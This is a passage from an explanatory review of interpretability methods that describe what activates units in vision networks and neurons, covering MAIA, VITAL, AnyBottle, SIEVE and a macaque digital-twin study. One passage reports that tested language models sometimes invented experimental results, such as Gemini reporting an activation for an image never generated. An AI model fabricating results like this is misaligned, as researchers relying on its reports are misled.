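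Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, give detailed numbers for a method that starts from photographs. They compute a photograph's embedding with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and compress it to a code $z$. They train the compressor so that codes of strongly activating images gather around one centre and codes of weakly activating images around another. To raise the activation, they move the code towards the first centre $\mu$:

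$$z' = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)z$$

A diffusion model then generates an image from the decoded result. The main method does not require gradient ascent for each image. The value of $\alpha$ controls how much the starting photograph affects the result, and at $\alpha = 1$ the photograph drops out of the formula.

Most of the measurements concern regions of the human visual cortex. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, BrainACTIV, which moves the embedding one way along a straight line to raise a response and the other way to lower it. Across seven regions, their pictures raised the predicted response more than BrainACTIV's in three, equally in one and less in three. Their pictures lowered the predicted response in all seven regions, by between 0.07 and 0.82 in standardised units, while BrainACTIV's lowered it in only three. A separate model predicted these responses,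 and nobody has yet shown the pictures to a person in a scanner. For artificial networks, the diffusion results consist of example pictures for two units, which are too few to judge how well the method finds units' facets.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) provides better evidence about network units, without using a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and uses about 50 real images as a guide. For a class unit, these are random photographs of the class, and for a hidden unit, they are the patches that activate it most. The optimiser matches the distribution of activations in several layers to their distribution on the real images, instead of maximising the unit's activation.

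VITAL compares the two distributions by sorting the activations in each and matching them in order, from smallest to largest. Suppose a channel has activations of 3, 9 and 1 at three positions of the new picture, and 2, 4 and 8 on the real images. The targets for the three positions are then 4, 8 and 2, and the mean squared error is 1. A picture that repeated the feature everywhere, with activations of 9, 9 and 9, would have an error of 25. Minimising this error discourages the repeated fragments that activation maximisation tends to produce.

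On 90 hidden units of ResNet-50, a VITAL picture activated the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen image from the unit's 50 top real images about 56% of the time, as measured by the area under the ROC curve. Two methods that directly maximise the activation scored 26% and 31%. The team also divided the photographs of three classes into 10 clusters each, as in the 2016 method. VITAL produced separate pictures for the separate clusters, and these stayed spread across the class.

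For class units, the choice of references affects how recognisable the pictures are. CLIP named the right class for 66.6% of VITAL's pictures, close to its 69.1% for real photographs and well above the 12.9% for MACO, one of the two direct methods. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to the references, the figure fell to 47.3%, but ResNet-50 itself still classified 99.9% of the pictures correctly. The references can therefore change what a picture looks like while the network still classifies it correctly. A picture built to resemble photographs of pineapples will look like a pineapple even if the unit doesn't use everything in it. The researchers partly address this by weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit, which for one mushroom class left mainly the cap.

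### From an optimiser to an agent

An agent that begins with exemplars must similarly choose where to start. If all its exemplars show ostriches against the sky, its first hypotheses will probably concern that facet. Exemplars from several clusters would suggest more hypotheses. This is an analogy, since the experiments above tested optimisers, not agents.

An agent searches using only the activation, without the 154,587 derivatives that guide an optimiser. If "a red striped wall" produces a weak response, the agent cannot tell from the number alone whether to change the colour or the stripes, so it has to test another prompt. *DEXTER* (2025) falls between the two approaches because it searches over words, but by training a text prompt so that the image Stable Diffusion generates from it activates the chosen unit.

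Because an agent doesn't follow a gradient, it also isn't held near one local optimum. It can test ostriches in one round and fishing reels in the next, provided that it thinks of both and the generator can draw them. An optimiser can reach a texture that has no name, which an agent might never describe. But where the optimiser turned a truck into a yellow dog, an agent could keep "truck" on its list, generate some trucks and measure the response.

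## Starting an agent's hypotheses from real images

An agent needs a list of hypotheses to test rather than a starting image. MAIA, an agent that Rott Shaham and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, often gets its first list from dataset exemplars. It then writes short Python programs that generate or edit images and measure the unit's activation on each.

### The agent and its tools

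MAIA is built around a vision-language model. The published experiments used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model writes code, a Python interpreter runs it, and the resulting numbers and pictures go back to the model. Unlike MILAN, MAIA needs no captioning network trained on human descriptions of units.

The code can use two classes, which in Python are named groups of functions and data. The System class represents the unit under study. The agent specifies the network, the layer and the unit's number, and can then pass in any list of images. For each image it receives the activation and a masked copy. The Tools class contains everything else:

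| Function | What the agent supplies | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| `dataset_exemplars` | The unit | The 15 images from the ImageNet validation set that activate the unit most, masked, with their activations |
| `text2image` | Written prompts | One generated image per prompt |
| `edit_images` | Prompts for the original images, and an editing instruction for each | Each original, followed by its edited version |
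| `summarize_images` | A set of images | A statement of what their unmasked regions have in common |
| `describe_images` | Images with titles | A separate description of each unmasked region |
| `log_experiment` | Activations, images and notes | An entry that later experiments can use |

The summarising and describing functions send the images to a new instance of GPT-4V that has no record of the earlier experiments or hypotheses. Rott Shaham and colleagues added them to limit confirmation bias, since an agent that already suspects neckties may see one in an ambiguous patch of cloth. They observed MAIA using these functions when earlier hypotheses had failed or when the images combined several things. The describing function is meant only for synthetic images, so the agent either interprets the exemplars itself or asks for a summary of the whole set.

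The log is the agent's memory. The agent chooses what to record, and later experiments can't use results it leaves out. A later agent, from *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), has an interface based on MAIA's, including a function that retrieves exemplars, but lets new code use variables from earlier experiments. Its programs could therefore keep the exemplars' activations and compare each new result with them directly. It can also run on newer models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

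### The cycle of hypotheses and tests

MAIA's prompt sets out a cycle for the agent to follow:

1. Write a program that runs an experiment on the unit and logs the results.
2. Summarise what the activating images have in common, ignoring any earlier hypotheses.
3. List several hypotheses, both general and specific, allowing for a unit that responds to more than one concept.
4. Write a new program that tests every hypothesis on the list.
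5. Revise the list in light of the results, and repeat until each hypothesis is proved or disproved.
6. Write a full description of what activates the unit, followed by a short label.

This cycle doesn't require the agent to look at exemplars first, or at all. Rott Shaham and colleagues found it interesting that MAIA often chose to begin with exemplars, though they don't report how often.

However, Rott Shaham and colleagues list the exemplar function first among the tools in the agent's specification, recommend it for its "good coverage" of the unit's behaviour, and include several sample programs that fetch the exemplars and summarise them. A language model that has just read this could easily start the same way, so the agent's choice is weak evidence that it worked out for itself that real images are a good place to start.

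The specification also claims that exemplars represent the unit's typical behaviour on real images, which is too strong. The fifteen exemplars are 0.03% of the 50,000 validation images, and they come from the very top of the ranking. They show what activates the unit most, but its typical response to a photograph may be close to zero.

The cycle works only if the model revises its hypotheses when the results call for it. In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues tried replacing GPT-4V with the open-source LLaVA-NeXT and with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Both models understood the task and wrote experiments, but they tended to describe the images instead of updating their hypotheses, and they sometimes invented results. After testing a picture of a dog standing on grass, for example, Gemini reported an activation for a cat lying on grass, a picture that nobody had generated.

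The dog on grass came from the sample programs in the specification. Both models often copied these samples instead of designing experiments for the unit they were studying. LLaVA-NeXT could also take only one image at a time, which makes it hard to see what 15 exemplars share. These models are now far out of date, but their failures show that good exemplars are not enough if the agent cannot use them.

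### From formal dress to a bow tie

*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, a news article from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that developed MAIA, describes a run in which the agent began by retrieving a unit's exemplars. They showed people in formal attire and close-ups of their chins and necks. From these, the agent proposed that the unit might respond to facial expressions, chins or neckties, and it designed experiments to test each. In one experiment, adding a bow tie to an image of a face raised the unit's activation.

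The exemplars narrowed a huge number of possibilities to three, but photographs of people in formal dress usually show a chin, an expression and something around the collar, so most of them fit all three hypotheses. The edit helped distinguish between the hypotheses because it changed the collar and, if it worked as intended, left the face unchanged.

Some invented activations show how a full set of tests might go:

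| Image | Activation |
|---|---|
| The 15 exemplars | 8.1 to 11.4 |
| Generated face, smiling, bare neck | 1.2 |
| The same face with a bow tie added | 8.6 |
| Generated close-up of a chin | 1.5 |
| Man in a suit with an open collar | 2.0 |
| Necktie on a hanger | 8.3 |

The smile and the chin are the same before and after the edit, so neither can explain the rise from 1.2 to 8.6. The suit with the open collar makes "formal clothing" unlikely, although it fits the exemplars well. The necktie on a hanger shows that the unit doesn't need a person in the picture. With results like these, "neckties and bow ties" would be a reasonable label.

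The single edit in the published account shows only that a bow tie raises the activation when someone is wearing it. The unit might still need both the tie and the face. Testing the same object in different settings can help, and Rott Shaham and colleagues give the example of a bow tie on a pet and on a child. The experiments on their project page, which demonstrate the individual tools, are also excerpts, and MAIA often runs many more before it reaches a conclusion.

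### An activation level to compare against

The agent can also use exemplars to judge whether a response is strong. Raw activations have no common scale, even within one network, so an activation of 2 could be weak for one unit and exceptional for another. Rott Shaham and colleagues tested units in ResNet-152, an image classifier, with pictures chosen to fit MAIA's descriptions. The average activation was 7.28 in the first layer and 0.78 in the next group of layers. An agent that knows the exemplars reached 8 to 11 can tell that 2.0 for the open-collared suit is low.

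MAIA's log can make this comparison automatically. The exemplar function can set an activation threshold, and if later results fall below it, the log entry includes an instruction to keep experimenting. This can stop an agent from accepting a hypothesis because one image activated the unit slightly more than the others, when all of them were far below the exemplars. The specification gives no formula for the threshold, so its strictness depends on the implementation.

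A threshold close to the exemplars' own activations would be hard to reach even with the right hypothesis, because the exemplars are the images that activate the unit most out of 50,000. Suppose 200 of those images are photographs of neckties, and the unit's 15 exemplars all come from that group. If a generated necktie behaves like one more photograph from the group, it has about a 7.5% chance of beating the weakest exemplar. With ten generated neckties, the chance that at least one does is a little over 50%.

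If the agent falls short of the threshold, it only has to run some extra experiments. A separate rule in MAIA's prompt could do more harm: "Only update your hypotheses if image activation values are higher than previous experiments." The rule is presumably meant to keep the agent from basing hypotheses on weak responses. Once the exemplars have produced high activations, a picture with an activation of 2 is poor evidence that its subject is what the unit responds to.

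However, a low activation can be strong evidence against a hypothesis that predicted a high one. Suppose the agent generates a man in a necktie, which gives an activation of 8.6, then replaces the tie with a plain shirt front, and the activation falls to 1.4. This is strong evidence for neckties, but neither picture activates the unit more than the best exemplar does. Taken literally, the rule would prevent the agent from revising its list, even to remove "chins", which appear in both pictures.

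Other parts of the prompt require the agent to draw conclusions from the data and to continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis. It can't disprove a hypothesis without learning from low activations, so the instructions conflict, and the outcome depends on how the language model resolves the conflict. The same rule appears in a prompt for finding biases in a classifier, where the agent must also find images that show the right object but give a *low* activation.

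A clearer rule would have the agent add a concept to its list only after a high activation, still judged against the exemplars, but let it remove one after a clear drop. This would not prevent every error, since MAIA sometimes settles too early on the subject of a single generated image that activates the unit more than the exemplars do.

### From photographs to words

The main text of the MAIA paper describes an editing function that accepts an image, but the version in the appendix accepts only a written prompt for the original image. With the appendix version, the agent can look at an exemplar but cannot edit it. To use what it learned from the photograph in a synthetic image, it has to describe it in a prompt.

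This matters when the description leaves out the feature that the unit responds to. Suppose all the exemplars for a unit show ties with diagonal stripes, and the agent writes "a man wearing a necktie". The generator may draw a plain tie. If the activation is low, the agent may drop neckties from its list, although a better prompt would have led it to the stripes. Textures and unusual camera angles are probably especially likely to be missed, because people often leave them out when they describe photographs.

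Starting from a generated picture also limits what an edit can reveal. An exemplar is known to activate the unit strongly, so a researcher can change one part at a time and see whether the activation falls. A picture generated from a description of the exemplar may activate the unit only weakly. Removing the tie from that picture could then lower the activation very little, even if the unit responds to the tie. The bow-tie experiment avoided this problem by *adding* the feature, which works well when the starting activation is low. But success with this method shows only that the feature can raise the activation, not that it caused the exemplars' high activations.

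Generating images from text prompts still has advantages. An edited photograph usually keeps its background, so a dog on grass stays on grass. A newly generated dog can stand in a kitchen, and a strong response to it is better evidence that the unit responds to dogs in general. Writing a prompt also forces the agent to state its hypothesis precisely enough to test. Ideally, an agent could edit the exemplars to find out what mattered in them and generate new images to find out how generally its description holds.

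### How much searching the exemplars save

The clearest advantage of starting from real images is that the agent doesn't have to guess what to test from nothing. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this could save. Suppose the concept that activates a unit appears in 1 of every 2,000 images, and an agent without exemplars writes prompts that hit it equally rarely. The probability that 100 independent prompts include it at least once is

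$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2000}\right)^{100} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. The agent would need 1,386 prompts for an even chance. A collection of 50,000 photographs, by contrast, would contain about 25 examples of the concept, and an exemplar search would return the strongest of them.

The size of the advantage depends on how common the concept is:

| Frequency of the concept | Chance that 100 prompts include it | Expected number in 50,000 photographs | Chance that the photographs include it |
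|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 250 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4.9% | 25 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.2% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.05 | 4.9% |

A hundred prompts is already a lot for one unit. Rott Shaham and colleagues gave eight interpretability researchers the same prompt and functions as MAIA and asked them to describe units. The researchers needed a median of 7 interactions per unit, and up to 39 for difficult ones, although one interaction can test several images.

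One scan of 50,000 photographs can provide exemplars for every unit in the network, because the network computes all of its units' activations as it processes each photograph. Generated images usually serve one unit at a time, and a diffusion model has to run many steps to make each one.

The calculation probably exaggerates the saving, because a language model's prompts aren't random draws from the world's photographs. A systematic agent might test clothes, animals, vehicles and buildings in its first round, and it might propose neckties far more often than 1 time in 2,000. It can also use partial successes. If formal clothing raises the activation slightly, the agent can try suits, shirts and ties next. If every ten prompts narrowed the possibilities by a factor of ten, the agent could find 1 concept among 2,000 in four rounds, or 40 prompts.

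How much the exemplars save therefore depends largely on how the unit responds to near misses. If the activation rises gradually as images get closer to the concept, an agent can follow it without exemplars. If it stays near zero until an image shows exactly the right concept, the agent has to guess, and the scan has a large advantage. The scan is also more useful for concepts that a language model would be unlikely to propose, such as an odd texture or a particular machine part.

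For very rare concepts, generated images can have the advantage over real ones. A collection of 50,000 photographs has only a 4.9% chance of including something that appears in one image in a million, but an agent that happens to think of it can have a picture generated. A concept that appears in one image in 10,000 would have about five examples in the collection, too few to fill a set of 15 exemplars, so the other ten would show something else. An agent that looked at the activations might notice a sudden drop after the fifth image, but a summary of what all 15 have in common could miss the concept.

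### AnyBottle's version of the agent

*AnyBottle*, from October 2026, puts exemplars in the agent's instructions, so the agent no longer has to choose them. It is a method for building concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first measure how strongly each of a set of concepts appears in an image, then decide using only those measurements. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features and start out unnamed.

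AnyBottle selects the features that a particular task needs, then has an agent name them. It selected about 34 features for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and about 447 for a dataset of skin lesions. With at most 25 rounds per feature, naming 34 features takes up to 850 rounds, while naming all 8,192 could take up to 204,800.

The agent is OpenMAIA, an open-source implementation of MAIA, and its language model is Qwen3-VL-8B, which the researchers ran locally. Before its first experiment, the agent receives the activations of the four strongest exemplars and a summary of what they show, which the same Qwen model wrote from the images. The prompt doesn't include the images themselves because they would not fit in the model's context window, the amount of input it can process at once.

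MAIA's model could see the exemplars but not edit them. The agent in *AnyBottle* starts with only a text summary of them, but its programs can retrieve and edit the photographs. One test suggested in its prompt is to remove the colour from an exemplar and check whether the feature still responds. The agent can recover details missing from the summary if it goes back to the images.

Four exemplars are also a weaker basis for a first hypothesis than 15. In the earlier example, where 95% of dog photographs show grass, a pure dog detector would have grass in all of its top four images about 81% of the time, but in all of its top 15 only about 46% of the time. The agent can retrieve up to 15 exemplars, but the opening summary covers only the top four.

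The prompt partly compensates for this by treating a label such as "dog" as a starting point. The agent has to ask whether the feature responds to shape, texture, colour, a part of the object or the surroundings, and explicitly rule out attributes the feature doesn't need. It also receives a heatmap of where the feature responds in each image, so it can distinguish a feature for dogs' faces from one for grass across the whole picture. At the end it reports its confidence from 0 to 100, with a reason based on the evidence it gathered.

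But the prompt also lets the agent answer immediately if the exemplar evidence is "already decisive". A run that ends this way has all the weaknesses of a one-pass description. MAIA's prompt, by contrast, requires several experiments before the final answer. The prompt in *AnyBottle* also includes repeated warnings that the dogs and grass in its sample code are not evidence about the feature, which suggests that copying from the samples was still a concern two years after the tests with LLaVA-NeXT and Gemini.

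Many of the resulting names look sensible. The agent named one feature "erect pointed animal ear at top of head", and its ten strongest test images show a consistent pattern. It named another "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of that feature's strongest images contain handles that more plausibly belong to chainsaws. The paper describes the common pattern as a mechanical fixture with a handle and calls the name too specific. The agent could have caught this by testing a generated picture of a chainsaw handle, which would probably have activated the feature too.

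The paper doesn't report how accurate the names are, and it leaves checking them, by people or by software, to future work. Its main results concern the classifiers, which came within about two percentage points of a conventional model's accuracy, or exceeded it, on all six image datasets. Those results don't depend on the names, because the features are chosen before they are named. *AnyBottle* therefore shows that researchers still start agents from real images in 2026, but it doesn't measure whether this makes the descriptions more accurate.

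## Generated and edited images as tests of a hypothesis

An agent can use synthetic images to distinguish between the hypotheses on its list only if the images show what it asked for and the unit responds to them much as it does to photographs.

### What synthetic images can test

A synthetic image can show the proposed concept in a new setting. For example, if a unit responded strongly to MAIA's images of a pet and a child wearing bow ties, that would favour "bow ties" over "men in formal dress", but it would not rule out a broader description such as "anything tied in a bow". To test that description, the agent needs a picture of a bow that isn't a bow tie, such as a ribbon on a parcel.

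An edit can change one attribute and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. The sample programs in MAIA's specification generate a dog standing on grass, then replace the dog with a lion or make it sit, run or eat. Other samples make similar comparisons without the editor, using prompts that differ in one phrase. In one prompt a fox and a rabbit watch a film under a starry sky, in another a bear replaces the rabbit, and in a third the sun is rising. But the generator draws each picture from scratch, so the fox's pose, the framing and the colours may also change. With one picture per prompt, any of these changes could explain a difference in activation. Averaging over many pictures reduces this problem, and a successful edit avoids it with just the original and the edited picture.

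Synthetic images can also combine things that photographs almost never show together. One experiment that Rott Shaham and colleagues use to illustrate MAIA adds antelope horns to a horse, so the image has the horns without the rest of the antelope. Nearly every photograph of antelope horns also shows an antelope's head and coat, so it would be hard to tell from photographs which of these a unit responds to.

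Some invented activations show what the edit can settle:

| Unit | Horse | Horse with horns | Antelope with horns | Antelope, horns replaced by fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to horns | 0.9 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| Needs horns on an antelope | 0.9 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| Responds to antelopes, with or without horns | 0.9 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 8.1 |

If the horned horse activates the unit strongly, horns are enough to activate it. If it doesn't, the agent can't yet drop horns from its list, because the unit may respond only when the horns and the antelope appear together. Only the edited antelope distinguishes the last two rows.

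However, the network was probably never trained on unusual combinations such as a horned horse, so its units' responses to these images may be a poor guide to their behaviour on photographs. A strong response is easier to interpret than a weak one, because a weak one could mean either that horns don't affect the unit or that the strange picture disrupted the earlier layers.

### What an edit can establish

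A trained vision network normally returns the same activation every time it receives the same image. So if an edit that adds a bow tie raises a unit's activation from 1.2 to 8.6, the changed pixels caused the rise, and no statistics are needed to show it. It is a further step to conclude that the *bow tie* caused it. Write $x$ for the original picture and $x'$ for the edited one. As a simplification, the difference has three parts:

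$$f(x') - f(x) = \Delta_{\text{tie}} + \Delta_{\text{stray}} + \Delta_{\text{traces}}$$

When the agent measures how an edit changes the unit's response, it can't separate the effect of the intended change from two other effects. One comes from anything else the editor altered, such as the collar or the lighting. The other comes from traces of the editing model, such as a slightly unnatural fine texture that the unit happens to respond to.

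A control edit gives a rough estimate of how much stray changes and editing traces affect the activation. For example, the agent could use the same editor to change the colour of the wall behind the person. If this raises the activation from 1.2 to only 1.5, stray changes and traces are unlikely to explain a rise to 8.6. If it raises the activation to 6, the bow-tie result is very weak evidence for the hypothesis.

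If the original picture also came from a generator, both pictures contain that generator's traces, which should largely cancel out when the two are compared. But only one of them has passed through the editor. An agent that edits a real exemplar, as *AnyBottle* allows, compares an untouched photograph with a processed one, so a control matters more.

Even a perfect edit is evidence only of how the input affects the unit's activation. To investigate how that activation affects the rest of the network, researchers can change the unit itself.

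### When the tools draw something else

MAIA's editing model, InstructPix2Pix, and Stable Diffusion v1.5 both date from 2022, and both sometimes failed to follow instructions. The table below lists the failures that Rott Shaham and colleagues document (left) and their likely consequences for a test (right).

| Failure | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| The editor leaves in an object it should remove | The activation stays high, so a correct hypothesis looks wrong |
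| The editor removes the wrong object | The activation may fall or stay the same for an irrelevant reason |
| The editor changes too much of the picture | The activation may fall whatever the unit responds to, so a wrong hypothesis looks right |
| The editor changes too little | The activation barely moves, so a correct hypothesis looks wrong |
| The generator ignores a negative, such as "a flagpole without a flag" | A unit that responds to flags appears to respond to bare flagpoles |
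| The generator adds or omits parts of the scene | The picture tests a different hypothesis from the one in the prompt |

They advise the agent to ask for replacements, such as "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt", instead of removals, such as "remove the bowtie". The tool's documentation repeats this advice and adds that edits should be fairly simple. The advice reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

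A replacement also puts something new in the picture. If the activation falls after a plain shirt replaces the bow tie, the missing tie is the likely reason, but the shirt might also suppress the unit. If the activation stays high, the shirt might activate the unit too. It helps to try several replacements, such as a scarf, a bare neck and a high collar, because the missing tie is then the only change that all the edited pictures share.

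The agent can catch some failures by looking at the pictures before it interprets the numbers. It can also get a description from a model that hasn't been given the hypothesis. That model describes only the region that activates the unit, because a mask darkens the rest of the picture. It will probably mention a tie that survived the edit and still drives the response, but it may well miss an unwanted change elsewhere. Rott Shaham and colleagues say that people still need to supervise MAIA to catch generation and editing errors.

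### What newer generators have changed

MAIA's descriptions improved when DALL-E 3 replaced Stable Diffusion v1.5, which suggests that the quality of the generator had limited the agent. More recent evidence comes from *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026), which studies macaque neurons but also tests how much of a photograph is preserved when it is turned into words and back into an image. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google vision-language model, wrote a long caption for each photograph, and Imagen 4.0, a Google text-to-image model, generated a new picture from the caption alone. The team then compared the two images using embeddings from another vision network, DINOv3.

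The new pictures were much closer to their own originals than to 100 random photographs. They generally kept the kind of object, its pose, the main colours and the rough layout, though the details varied. For example, a rainbow lorikeet kept its plumage and posture, and an orange car wheel kept its colour and shape. An agent using these models can therefore describe a fairly specific scene and expect to get something close to it.

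Descriptions often failed to specify position, size and orientation, and the generator had no way to find the angle a particular neuron prefers. Lad and colleagues therefore rotate each generated picture through a full range of angles, shift it slightly and rescale it by up to 10%, keeping the version with the strongest predicted response. The same method could help with an artificial unit that detects edges at one angle. Without it, a correct description such as "a thin diagonal edge" could fail because the picture shows the edge at the wrong angle.

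The team also noticed that descriptions of space improved from one generation of models to the next, but they did not measure the improvement. They did not use an editing model, so their results don't show whether newer editors make fewer stray changes than InstructPix2Pix. Such editors are still needed, because the 2025 agent from *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* edits images by prompt to make controlled comparisons.

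### The activation rate

An agent that tests one or two pictures per hypothesis can easily be misled by a lucky or unlucky drawing. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, generate a set of pictures for each concept and count how many activate the unit strongly. Their method, SIEVE, has no agent and follows a fixed sequence:

1. **Select units.** For each unit, divide the 99th percentile of its activations on real images by the median. Keep the unit if the ratio exceeds 10. A unit with a 99th percentile of 5.0 and a median of 0.4 has a ratio of 12.5 and passes, while one with 2.0 and 0.5 has a ratio of 4 and fails.
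2. **Select images.** Take the 20 real images that activate the unit most, and crop each to the region with the highest activation.
3. **Cluster.** Group the crops by visual similarity. A standard measure of how compact and well separated the groups are, the silhouette score, determines their number.
4. **Form concepts.** Use CLIP to compare each group with a fixed list of concepts, and keep the two that match best on average.
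5. **Generate.** Give each concept to Stable Diffusion as a prompt, and draw several pictures from different random noise.
6. **Verify.** Measure the unit's activation on these pictures, and discard concepts that activate it too rarely.

Exemplar searches return top images even for a unit with no clear preference. Selecting units addresses this weakness. Clustering allows for units that respond to more than one concept, just as it gave an image optimiser a separate starting point for each facet.

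The verification score is the activation rate. For $n$ generated pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

$$\text{AR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_k) > T\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the activation exceeds $T$ and 0 otherwise. The threshold $T$ is the activation that only 1% of the real images exceed. In a collection of 50,000 photographs, a generated picture must therefore do about as well as the top 500, which is much easier than matching the top 15.

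Suppose that a unit's threshold is 4.0 and that SIEVE draws five pictures for each of three concepts:

| Concept | Activations | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Curly coat" | 6.1, 5.2, 4.8, 7.0, 4.4 | 1.0 |
| "Dog" | 4.6, 1.2, 0.8, 5.1, 2.0 | 0.4 |
| "Park" | 0.3, 1.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.0 |

The dog pictures activate the unit only when the generator happens to give the dog the right coat. In a real case from a ResNet-18, the same exemplars suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The first had an activation rate of 0.98 and the second 0.26.

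The second figure shows that a few pictures may establish little. If each picture of a small round beard has a 26% chance of passing the threshold, an agent that generates three has a probability of $1 - 0.74^3 \approx 0.59$ of seeing at least one strong response. The prompt in *AnyBottle* recommends one to three prompts or edits per block of code, so its agent needs to repeat a test before relying on the result.

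The main results concern units in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Method | Mean activation rate |
|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 45.0% |
| MILAN | 46.1% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% |
| SIEVE without verification | 72.9% |
| SIEVE | 86.3% |

Ji and colleagues report that SIEVE's concepts activate their units about 1.5 times as often as those of the best earlier method. But SIEVE discards every concept whose activation rate is below the mean and then averages the rest, which must raise the score. In the example above, the mean of the three concepts is 0.47, so SIEVE drops "dog" and "park" and the mean rises to 1.0, although "curly coat" describes the unit no better than before. The fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect is 72.9% to 57.9%, a ratio of about 1.26. The filter is still useful to someone who wants only reliable labels, but they would also need to know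 how many concepts it removes, which the paper doesn't report.

SIEVE's advantage almost disappears when the correct label is known. For the class outputs of the same ResNet-50, the researchers measured how similar each proposed concept was to the class name, using a scale based on CLIP. SIEVE scored 0.791, and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.787 or 0.794, depending on its list of concepts. This may be because class outputs are easy to label, but the result suggests that a much higher activation rate doesn't always mean a much better description.

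One reason is that the rate doesn't show when a description is too narrow. If a unit responds to any curly coat, "a brown curly-coated dog on grass" will score close to 1.0, since every picture contains a curly coat. To find the limits of a concept, an agent needs pictures that leave out parts of the description, such as a curly-coated sheep or a curly wig.

The image generator may cause a low activation rate. When Ji and colleagues applied SIEVE to a ResNet-18 trained on aerial images of land, the mean rate was 75.5%, compared with 84.4% for a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of places. The generated images differed from the aerial ones in viewpoint and texture. Poorer concepts from CLIP probably also lowered the rate, and the rate alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

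The team also switched off individual units. Switching off a ResNet-50 unit that responds mainly to cats' eyes reduced the network's accuracy mostly on kinds of cat. This supports the label by showing that the network uses the unit to recognise cats, which generated pictures can't show.

### The same test on neurons in a monkey's brain

Lad and colleagues, who include one of MAIA's lead authors, apply a similar method to biological neurons. Researchers cannot show a monkey a million photographs while recording from its brain, so the team uses a digital twin, a network fitted to predict recorded neurons' responses to images. Their twins cover 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate area. They kept only neurons whose responses the twin predicted reasonably well, which excluded 16% of the recorded neurons in V1 and 48% in V4.

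For each neuron, the twin predicts responses to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The team selects the 15 most activating and, where possible, the 15 least activating. Gemini then summarises the captions of each set in a hypothesis. It uses captions because vision-language models still have trouble comparing many images at once, especially when the shared feature is something like an angle or contour. One V4 hypothesis describes a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature, while the V1 hypotheses mostly concern edges, stripe widths and contrast, consistent with decades of earlier research.

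To test a hypothesis, Gemini writes 15 prompts that keep the proposed feature but vary everything else, and Imagen generates the pictures. After the search over angles, positions and sizes, the team checks whether the neuron's response to the best picture falls within the most extreme 5% or 1% of its responses to natural photographs. As a control, they apply the same search to random photographs.

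| Neurons | In the extreme 5% (control) | In the extreme 1% (control) |
|---|---|---|
| V4, activating | 96.1% (8.8%) | 84.4% (0.0%) |
| V4, suppressing | 97.6% (13.3%) | 78.9% (0.0%) |
| V1, activating | 96.1% (8.1%) | 80.6% (0.7%) |
| V1, suppressing | 56.6% (23.5%) | 47.8% (4.0%) |

These differences are very large, but the control appears to be too weak. If the best of 15 random photographs counted for each neuron, it would be in the top 5% by luck for about $1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 54\%$ of neurons, even without any rotation. The control's 8.8% is far lower, so the random photographs can't have had as many chances. For the top 1%, luck would give about 14%. The activating hypotheses still do far better than luck, and so do the suppressing ones in V4. In V1, the 56.6% for suppression is close to the 54% expected from luck, and only the result for the extreme 1% is clearly better.

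The suppressing images test a second prediction, which can fail even when the prediction about activating images succeeds. Many visual neurons fire at a moderate rate even without their preferred feature, and certain images lower that rate. In such neurons, the least activating photographs had as much in common as the most activating ones. A description based only on the top photographs would omit what suppresses the neuron. In V1, that description would have seemed nearly complete because the activating hypotheses passed so often, but the team could not describe what suppresses many of the same neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that many different features may suppress a V1 neuron, or that language and image generators are too imprecise for the fine patterns involved.

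This extra test only works for units whose activation can fall. Lad and colleagues left out the suppressing images for 39 neurons in V4 and 95 in V1 that respond strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. Many artificial units have the same limitation, because the network replaces negative sums with zero. Thousands of photographs may then tie for the lowest activation, and the 15 that a search returns may have nothing in common. Class logits can be negative, so their least activating images could be informative.

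The team also tested whether the generated pictures preserve the differences between neurons. They measured how similar each pair of neurons was by comparing the whole population's responses to each neuron's top photographs, then did the same with the generated pictures. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1, while shuffling the neurons' labels gave values close to zero. So the generated pictures preserve some of the differences but lose a good deal, particularly in V1.

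All these responses are the twin's predictions, and the team has not yet shown the generated pictures to a monkey. A researcher studying a vision network can avoid this problem by running the pictures through the network itself. But both kinds of study have another limitation. Gemini, Imagen and the network inside the V4 twin all learned from images much like those in ImageNet, which also supplied the photographs for the search. They may therefore match on features that are common in such images, and the method might work less well on drawings or scientific images.

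The random photographs also contain no traces of Imagen, so the control can't show whether some neurons in the twin respond to generated pictures as such. Pictures generated from another neuron's description would be a better control, because they would contain the same traces but a different feature.

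## Whether real and generated images together beat either alone

The fourth premise in the case for seeding was that real and generated images together find more than either alone. Generated images can test a description, but that does not show that an agent also needs real ones. To test the premise, researchers must have the same agent describe the same units with different tools, then score the descriptions. Rott Shaham and colleagues ran such a test on MAIA and concluded that it does best with both kinds of image, but their published numbers support only part of that conclusion.

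### How predictive evaluation works

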